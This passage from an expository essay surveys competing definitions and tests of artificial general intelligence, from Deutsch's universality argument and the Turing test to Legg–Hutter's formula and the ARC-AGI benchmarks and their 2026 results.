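The analogy with computers gives Deutsch some support. In a programming language where the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before it starts, programs can multiply, sort lists, find prime numbers and do nearly everything else people want from software. But they cannot compute everything a computer can. The standard example is Ackermann's function, which grows too fast for them. If the language also allows loops that continue until some condition holds, its programs can compute anything any computer can. As Deutsch says, a small change has removed the limit. But the limited language was already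 extremely broad, and a mind might likewise fall short of universality and still cope with almost everything anybody asked of it. It would be strange to call that mind narrow.

The third step is harder to defend. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, which proved that one is possible, but nobody has a comparable proof for explanations. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out the steps of any calculation, but a child can carry out the steps of long division without knowing why they work. Deutsch could answer that the child can ask why and eventually find out. That is true of long division, but the argument was supposed to establish that it is true of every possible explanation.

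Deutsch also gives no way to detect the ability. Readers discussing *Creative blocks* on the forum LessWrong quote a passage that describes what distinguishes human brains as "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and impossible to specify in the way other features of a program are specified. Another reader objected that creativity must use some form of search. If so, it probably comes in degrees, because one search can be faster or wider than another. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses and are not derived from data. On that view, a search needs a set of candidates, and a new explanation may require ideas outside that set.

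Recent mathematics makes this harder to maintain. The AGI Society recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Deutsch could reply that people had posed the problem long before. In The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we recognise general intelligence in people by telling their story. But choosing which problems to care about is a different ability from solving them. A machine that chose no problems of its own could still create good explanations for anyone who asked, and Deutsch's original argument gives no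 clear reason to deny that it would be general.

### Language as a gateway

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, also compare minds with computers, but they conclude that AI has already crossed the threshold. Their *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) likens the language models of the time to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer, it could repeat instructions and choose between them depending on a result. For this reason, people regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that early language models were also general, despite their many faults.

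In their view, the models were general mainly because of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the user's prompt instead of from training. The user can give a few examples or just describe the task. In one of their sample prompts, the user defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. ("Give" and "take" are one such pair.) Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks before they train it, but users of a language model can invent new tasks after training, including ones its designers never thought of.

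This difference is real and doesn't depend on how well the model performs. It explains how Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can describe general intelligence as a "multidimensional scorecard" and still see a discontinuity between narrow and general systems. Performance can improve smoothly even if the range of possible tasks expands all at once.

They are in fact suspicious of sudden jumps in performance, and they cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on how marking schemes create them. If a model has a probability p of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others, its probability of getting the whole answer right is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 3 per cent to 33 per cent and then to 77 per cent. An examiner who gives no credit for partly correct answers will see arithmetic ability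 appear suddenly, although the model has been improving all along.

The problem with the gateway argument is that a model can accept a request and still fail to carry it out. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 invented citations and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. They claim that the models are competent at nearly any "information task" that people can do, provided it can be posed and answered in ordinary language and has a measurable result. This range is wide, but it excludes physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots as no more than "Emerging AGI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, responded more harshly in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing the essay to Marvin Minsky's reported belief in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer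 vision.

Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase recalls the "NP-complete" problems of computer science, where a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving a huge class of others. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and Agüera y Arcas thinks this knowledge makes every other task possible.

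The argument lacks the kind of conversion used to prove that a problem is NP-complete. Computer scientists show how to convert every other problem in NP into that problem, so that solving it also solves the others. Describing a task in words converts it into a prompt, but the model still has to be able to do the task.

Musser raises a different objection, that language is a separate faculty in humans. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other software where they are weak. The reply is fair, because people with brain damage show that a mind can be general without language, while Agüera y Arcas only needs language to be enough for a machine. But their case does mean that language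 is at most one route to generality and cannot be the definition of it.

His wider theory makes the threshold less dramatic. According to a 2026 interview published by MIT's Poggio Lab, he thinks intelligence is prediction, and that it has developed continuously from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. The threshold is therefore a jump in the range of tasks a system can do, rather than the start of intelligence.

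Two other pioneers of AGI disagree with him in Musser's article. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. He says it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. No human being meets that standard, so it cannot be the minimum for general intelligence, though Bach has a point about how much data the models need. Ben Goertzel says that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do himself, which would be compatible with human-level ability. His other complaint, that the model lacks a creative spark, is a stronger objection and brings his view closer to Deutsch's.

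### Passing a test

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that passing a well-constructed test should be enough for a machine to count as intelligent, even if it isn't built in the way some critics insist on, for instance with explicit symbols and logic. If passing isn't enough, they say, someone should improve the test. Turing took much the same approach in 1950. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too ill-defined to discuss, so he replaced it with the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

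A judge can bring up almost any subject in conversation, so Turing's test samples a wide range of abilities. In his sample dialogue, the judge asks the machine to write a sonnet, add two numbers and choose a chess move. The machine declines to write the sonnet, and it pauses for about thirty seconds before giving the wrong sum.

The wrong answer shows a flaw in the game as a measure of intelligence. A machine that did arithmetic like a calculator would be recognized as a machine, so it has to hide its strengths, and the judge measures how closely it resembles a person. Resemblance is also fairly easy to fake. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention Mitsuku, an older chatbot that occasionally fooled judges by abruptly changing the subject. Defenders of the game can ask for expert judges and longer conversations, which would expose such tricks, but then the result depends on how expert the judges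 are and how long the conversations last.

Success at conversation did not settle the argument. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), the interviewer takes it as obvious that AI learned to talk like a human long ago, then asks whether a model must also learn continuously to be AGI.

Other proposed tests require more than talk. Scientific American mentions Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a more systematic test, the employment test, of whether machines can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. It doesn't penalize a machine for working faster than a person, and the range of jobs, from cleaning houses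 to examining accounts, gives a much better sample of human abilities than conversation does. But Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, which is a scale that becomes a threshold only once somebody picks a fraction.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets the threshold at "most", defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that this definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They say we shouldn't, and that AI therefore could not do the researcher's job however capable it was.

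They also point out that people move on to other work when machines take over a task. This makes the definition unstable. Suppose all the work in a small economy is worth £100 billion a year, and a system meets the definition by outperforming people at tasks worth £60 billion. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by nine-tenths, so the same work is worth only £6 billion, while the remaining tasks are still worth £40 billion. The system now outperforms people at 6/46, or 13 per cent, of economically valuable work, so it no longer counts as AGI even though it has lost no abilities.

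An examiner could avoid this by fixing a list of jobs and their values as of a particular date, as statisticians do with the basket of goods in a price index. The examiner could also ask what a system could do if the law allowed it. But the standard would still be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can imitate real workplaces convincingly enough, so we might only find out whether a system meets the standard after employers have tried it nearly everywhere.

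### AI that does AI research

The economic definition appeals to people who care more about what AI will do to the world than about the meaning of "general". Instead of checking the long list of jobs, they could watch for AI that can do AI research unaided. Such an AI could help develop the abilities it still lacked, perhaps quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats this as a separate event from AI reaching full breadth. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for a Superhuman AI Researcher at roughly the point where an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their broader category is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

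In November 2026 all of them expected the automated researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave the broader system a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even the author who expected the fastest progress had given the researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Their own model had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4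 per cent, even with its most aggressive settings. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the automated researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Such a system could arrive before AI has the full range of human abilities. It would not need to judge music or hear whether two words rhyme, both of which count towards the hundred-point scale. It would still need many abilities, since running a research programme involves planning, choosing experiments and tracking results over months. The full range could also come first, since an AI that matched a well-educated adult in every domain might be useless at frontier research, as most well-educated adults are. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that we might have AGI while still being far from AI that improves itself, "or vice versa".

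How much this threshold matters depends on what happens after AI crosses it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to remain limited by computing power, by the need to collect data and interact with the real world, and by researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas. In a small pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that the rate of AI progress would more than triple if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. The experts disagreed. Since then, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has made a large effect more plausible, but human researchers were still involved, so we can't infer from it how much progress would speed up without them.

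More than one consequence may also be worth watching for. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that looking for a single AGI moment is a mistake because AI's abilities are so jagged. AI might already have some dangerous capabilities while remaining weak elsewhere. Someone worried about cyberattacks, for example, needs a threshold for hacking ability and has no reason to wait for an automated researcher.

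### The "AGI era" and the vanished clause

Fried (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and that its executives suggested this might be the moment when AI equalled human capabilities. Brockman, the company's president, was less definite than the headlines. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". According to Siegler, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the press briefing.

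Five days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim. He had made the same announcement earlier that year, when, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he cited the popularity of AI agents. The AGI Society points out that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition or a test. Without one, their statements add little to the evidence from Astra's results.

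Academics have argued for the claim more fully. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a 2026 commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that such announcements should not change anyone's plans. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see when it worked and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI has neither property, because no particular level of capability stands out and new technologies take decades to spread through an economy, as companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. AI has improved enormously since their essay appeared in May 2025, but this part of the argument does not depend on how capable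 the models are. The argument is weaker if the threshold is automated research. They concede that AI improving itself could have some discontinuous effects even if most industries were slow to adopt AI, and they want early warning systems for such self-improvement.

The concept of AGI can still be useful without a sharp boundary. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, but some people are clearly bald. According to supervaluationism, one philosophical account of vagueness, a statement containing a vague word is definitely true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and borderline otherwise.

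A pocket calculator falls short of every threshold described here, so it is definitely not general. An ordinary adult can create explanations, use language and pass for human. But no individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and very few could do frontier AI research. If ordinary adults are generally intelligent, neither of these last two thresholds can be the right way to make "generally intelligent" precise. They are thresholds for economic power and self-improvement, which may matter more, but a machine could fall short of both and still be as general as a person. The best AI systems of late 2026 are borderline on the remaining thresholds. They have mastered language and can hold a human conversation, but people still dispute whether they create explanations in Deutsch's sense.

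A practical line, like the voting age, doesn't have to follow the boundary of the concept, but it does have to suit the decision that depends on it. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* shows that OpenAI and Microsoft spent years looking for such a line. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI" technologies to it, but the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose to determine when that period would end. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would require systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

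Profits are a poor guide to breadth, although accountants can estimate them. A narrow product might have qualified as AGI if it earned enough, while a system with every human ability might not have if competitors offered the same thing cheaply. The expert panel of October 2025 could have considered a system's abilities directly, though it would have faced the disagreements described above. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies dropped AGI as a condition and capped OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

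## The case for learning ability instead of a list of abilities

A newborn baby would score almost zero on the hundred-point scale and fail all the tests described so far, from Turing's game to running a research laboratory. Within a few years the same child will speak a language and recognise thousands of objects. Some researchers conclude that a list of abilities is the wrong way to assess intelligence, because it records only what a system can do now. They think intelligence is how well a system acquires abilities it doesn't yet have.

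Other positions also value learning. DeepMind's taxonomy lists it as one of ten faculties, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called early language models general mainly because they could learn a task from a prompt. On the learning view, however, the other abilities are products of learning, and a developer who adds them some other way has not made the system more intelligent. People who hold this view have to decide how to measure learning and on which tasks.

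### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published the most sweeping answer in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", in the words that Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote from their paper. Legg and Hutter took "wide" to its limit and included every environment that a computer could simulate. Their formula for what they call universal intelligence is

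Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a card game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
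- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose a specialist gets the maximum reward in one environment with K = 3 and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 2⁻³ = 0.125. A generalist that gets the maximum reward in 100 environments with K = 10, and nothing elsewhere, scores 100 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.098. The specialist scores higher, although the generalist has mastered a hundred times as many environments. The generalist would need 129 environments to outscore the specialist, or more than 131,000 if each took 20 bits to describe.

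The formula gives a higher score to an agent that does well in more environments, but it gives complicated environments much less weight than simple ones. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it is in should therefore treat a simple one as more likely.

An agent has to learn because it isn't told which environment it is in. For example, two environments might each have a left and a right button and allow ten presses. In the first, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.1, and in the second, the right button does. An agent that always presses left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An agent that starts with left and switches after an unrewarded press scores 1 and 0.9. No fixed sequence of presses does well in both, so to score highly across many environments, an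 agent must work out which one it is in and adjust. But the formula measures only reward. An agent with the rules of a thousand games built in would do very well as soon as it recognised the game, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition therefore emphasises ability over adaptability.

A more basic problem is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all environments in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and simulate it. The short program would then describe that environment in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the complexity it had just found. Researchers can still find upper limits, since K is no greater than the length of any program that simulates the environment, but in general they can't rule out a shorter program.

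The score also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That difference is negligible for an environment with a complexity of a million bits but matters a great deal for simple ones, which carry most of the weight. If the specialist's environment took 13 bits on a different machine and each of the generalist's still took 10, the specialist's score would fall from 0.125 to about 0.0001, and the generalist would be ahead by a factor of 800. Neither machine is the correct one, so someone with a favourite program could choose a machine that makes that program's best environment very simple.

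Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they had defined intelligence without providing a usable test of it. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a related, more practical measure, the anytime universal intelligence test. According to the AGI Society, it generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents of very different speeds and levels of ability. Any such test has to use a finite sample of environments, and its designers have to decide how to generate them.

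### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a definition that separated learning from its results. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He expressed this in the mathematics of program length, so his exact formula is as hard to calculate as Legg and Hutter's. A simplified form is

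intelligence ≈ the average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system had already encountered.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game, so that both have a skill of 1, and the generalisation difficulty for both is 0.5. Each started with 10 units of prior knowledge. One needed 40 units of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.01. The other needed 990 and scores 0.5 ÷ (10 + 990) = 0.0005. They play equally well, but on Chollet's definition the first is twenty times as intelligent, at least for this game.

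This is why Chollet doesn't count skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training data as a sign of intelligence. A developer can make a system better at almost any task by writing in more knowledge or paying for more training data, but both also increase the denominator of the fraction. If the training covers the task so thoroughly that nothing new remains, generalisation difficulty falls to zero and so does the score. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, came largely from the intelligence of IBM's engineers.

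Language models can also acquire skill at a test whose puzzles have stayed secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run tests based on Chollet's ideas, describes the process in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles similar to those in the test. Software checks the answers, the model trains on the reasoning that worked, and the cycle repeats, possibly for millions of puzzles. By the end, every puzzle in the real test is close to one that the model has seen.

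The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention the benchmark or any colours. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, many of which are public, though it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from them.

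The learning view can also explain jagged profiles as the result of skill that developers have bought. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and its answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, so developers have invested heavily in them. On this account, GPT-5's full marks for mathematics reflect that investment, and its strengths and weaknesses are little evidence of how it would cope with something new.

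The hardest question for Chollet's definition is what to count as experience. A language model may learn a new game in a few dozen moves, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. The model is a very inefficient learner if that text counts, which was Joscha Bach's complaint, but it may be an excellent one if only the moves count. The same difficulty arises with people, who bring to the game years of childhood and whatever evolution built into their brains. Chollet's practical solution is to design tasks that depend only on knowledge nearly everybody has, and then compare how much new experience each player needs.

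### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The program that won a competition on these puzzles in 2020 got about 20 per cent right by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6 per cent on it.

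ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or how to win. To advance through the levels, the player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

The designers tried to limit the prior knowledge that would help a player to a few basics: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and green never means "go". The designers treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately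 different from them.

The measure of learning is the number of actions the AI takes to complete a level. If a typical successful person takes h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score is (h/a)², capped slightly above the human standard. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 per cent, and one that takes twice as many gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

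In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5 per cent. On 2 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a provider adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In one run with the adapter, which scored 98.6 per cent overall, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used about half as many.

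Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records where the player is, that it is carrying nothing and which way it is facing. It also wrote down rules for how objects interacted and used them to plan sequences of moves. Once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even an AI that could win the games would need many more actions than a person.

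The two harnesses make comparisons with earlier models tricky. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in July, in a harness that, as The Decoder explains, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that failure to the test conditions. The fair comparison is therefore between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, a point that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes against anyone who would use 99.9. The jump is still enormous. (Whether the harness belongs to the system under test is a separate question.)

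The human standard is also higher than average human performance. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two completed every level. "Humans can solve 100 per cent of the games" therefore means that some people can solve each one, though an average person might well get stuck. The median number of actions on a level comes only from the people who completed it, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. That is a stronger result than beating the typical player, although the median for a hard level may come from just a few people.

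Efficiency looks different if we count money instead of actions. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers cost roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, and most of that paid for their time. The energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. The scoring rule doesn't count anything a model does between moves, so a machine can save actions by spending more on computation. This is reasonable if actions are the scarce resource, as they are for a robot that might break something. But Chollet's phrase "as efficiently as a human" doesn't specify which resource to count, and whether a machine meets that standard depends on the choice.

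### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that other models soon caught up. By 20 November the scores were 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With the standard harness, the scores were lower and the order was different. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model.

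ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and repeated this after Astra's success. The Next Web reports that Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games cover only a small part of that range, and they have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. They also test learning over a short period, since designers aimed for games that people could finish within about twenty minutes. A nurse or an electrician learns over years, and much of what they learn in the first year is useful only because they still remember it in the third.

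It is also hard to tell how much of Astra's skill came from training on similar games. The foundation tries to keep systems specially prepared for its games off the official leaderboard, but the format was public well before Astra came out, so OpenAI had time to do such training. The private games reduce this problem but don't remove it. Astra's low action counts show that it could adapt to unfamiliar rules as it played, but not how unfamiliar those rules were.

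Its competition for independent teams shows more clearly how human ingenuity contributes to a score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an openly available language model and scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Each agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files for later use. The model's internal settings don't change in response to the test games. This procedure can reasonably be described as learning, but a person designed it. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

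In an extreme example, the foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one whose designers had worked from a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness had supplied a strategy for some games without making the model better at finding strategies.

Very narrow methods can solve even the earlier puzzles, which were supposed to resist this kind of preparation. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year before, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. The commercial model could also write software and discuss history. So an ARC score can be evidence of learning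 ability in a system that already does many other things, but it is much weaker evidence that a system is broad. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

### Are people general?

Chollet still uses the word "general" and compares machines with people. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think both choices are mistakes. In February 2026 they argued that human intelligence is specialised and that AI researchers should pursue adaptability instead of generality.

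Goldfeder and colleagues say that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, recognising objects and planning a few steps ahead. These tasks seem easy because we are so well adapted to them, while chess seems hard because our ancestors had no need for it. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, they say, since an ordinary computer can now beat him. People also can't navigate by echoes as well as bats do. We think our abilities are general, they argue, because we cannot perceive what we are missing.

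The chess example shows that human ability is shallow compared with a computer's, but it isn't evidence about range. Carlsen can also cook, drive and read a contract, even though he loses to chess programs. Echolocation is a better example because most people can't do it at all. Some blind people, though, have taught themselves to detect walls and parked cars by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, but they learned a skill that humans did not evolve to have.

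Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Their proposal is close to Chollet's, but they drop the word "general" and don't treat the human level as a target. They don't define which tasks are useful, although they mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria.

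The argument had already begun on social media in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise their reply as saying that nobody expects a brain to do well in all computable environments, and that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis wrote that brains are "extremely general" in this sense.

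Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or data. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, a real person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but most possible tasks are nothing like the ones anybody wants to solve. One kind of task is to give the correct yes or no for every possible set of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. There are about a billion such sets, so there are about 2^(1,000,000,000) different tasks of this kind. Nearly all of them have no pattern, and the only way to learn one is to memorise about a billion unrelated answers. No person could do that, and with 100 questions no computer could either. Every finite thing is limited in this way, so the limit can't explain what is special about people.

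Hassabis's reply also has a weakness, which it shares with the first step of Deutsch's argument. Every laptop is a universal computer too, so universal computation doesn't explain people's impressive ability to learn so many different things with limited time and memory. The two sides mostly disagree about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues think that calling a limited ability "general" is a contradiction, but people often use such words for things that have limits. For example, an all-terrain vehicle can't drive across the seabed.

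### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that definitions which demand true generality conflict with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, if every possible problem is equally likely, all programs that search for the best solution to a problem perform equally well on average, as long as they don't check the same solution twice. Wolpert had already proved similar results for programs that learn from examples.

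Suppose a learner sees a lamp that is either on or off each night, and after three nights it predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four nights, all assumed to be equally likely. If the lamp has been on all three nights, only on-on-on-on and on-on-on-off remain, and they are equally likely. A learner that expects the lamp to stay on will be right half the time, and so will one that expects it to go off. The same is true after any other three nights, so no method of prediction is better than tossing a coin.

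Now suppose the lamp is often stuck. The sequences "always on" and "always off" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other 14 share the remaining 1/2, so each of those has a probability of 1/28. After three nights on, the chance of a fourth is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/28) = 7/8. The learner that expects more of the same is now right seven times out of eight, and the one that expects a change is right one time in eight.

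The theorem therefore depends on all problems being equally likely, and in the real world they aren't. Unsupported objects fall today as they did yesterday, and words usually mean the same thing from one page to the next. A learner that expects such regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems. Legg and Hutter built a similar expectation into their definition by giving simple environments more weight. The weighting also weakens the objection that no agent with finite resources could meet their standard. The weights shrink so quickly that all the environments beyond some finite number together add almost nothing to the score, so an agent doesn't need to do well in all of them.

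The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. If all problems were equally likely, a specialist would do no better on average than a generalist, and neither would do better than random guessing. A specialist has an advantage only if its designers know which problems it will face. Goldfeder and colleagues sometimes use a weaker version, that no single method is best for every problem. That is much easier to believe, but a system can be general without being the best at anything, as most people are.

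The theorem does support their view that every learner needs assumptions about its world. No system can be good at learning regardless of what there is to learn. Chollet accepts this too, so he measures efficiency over a stated scope of tasks and takes priors into account.

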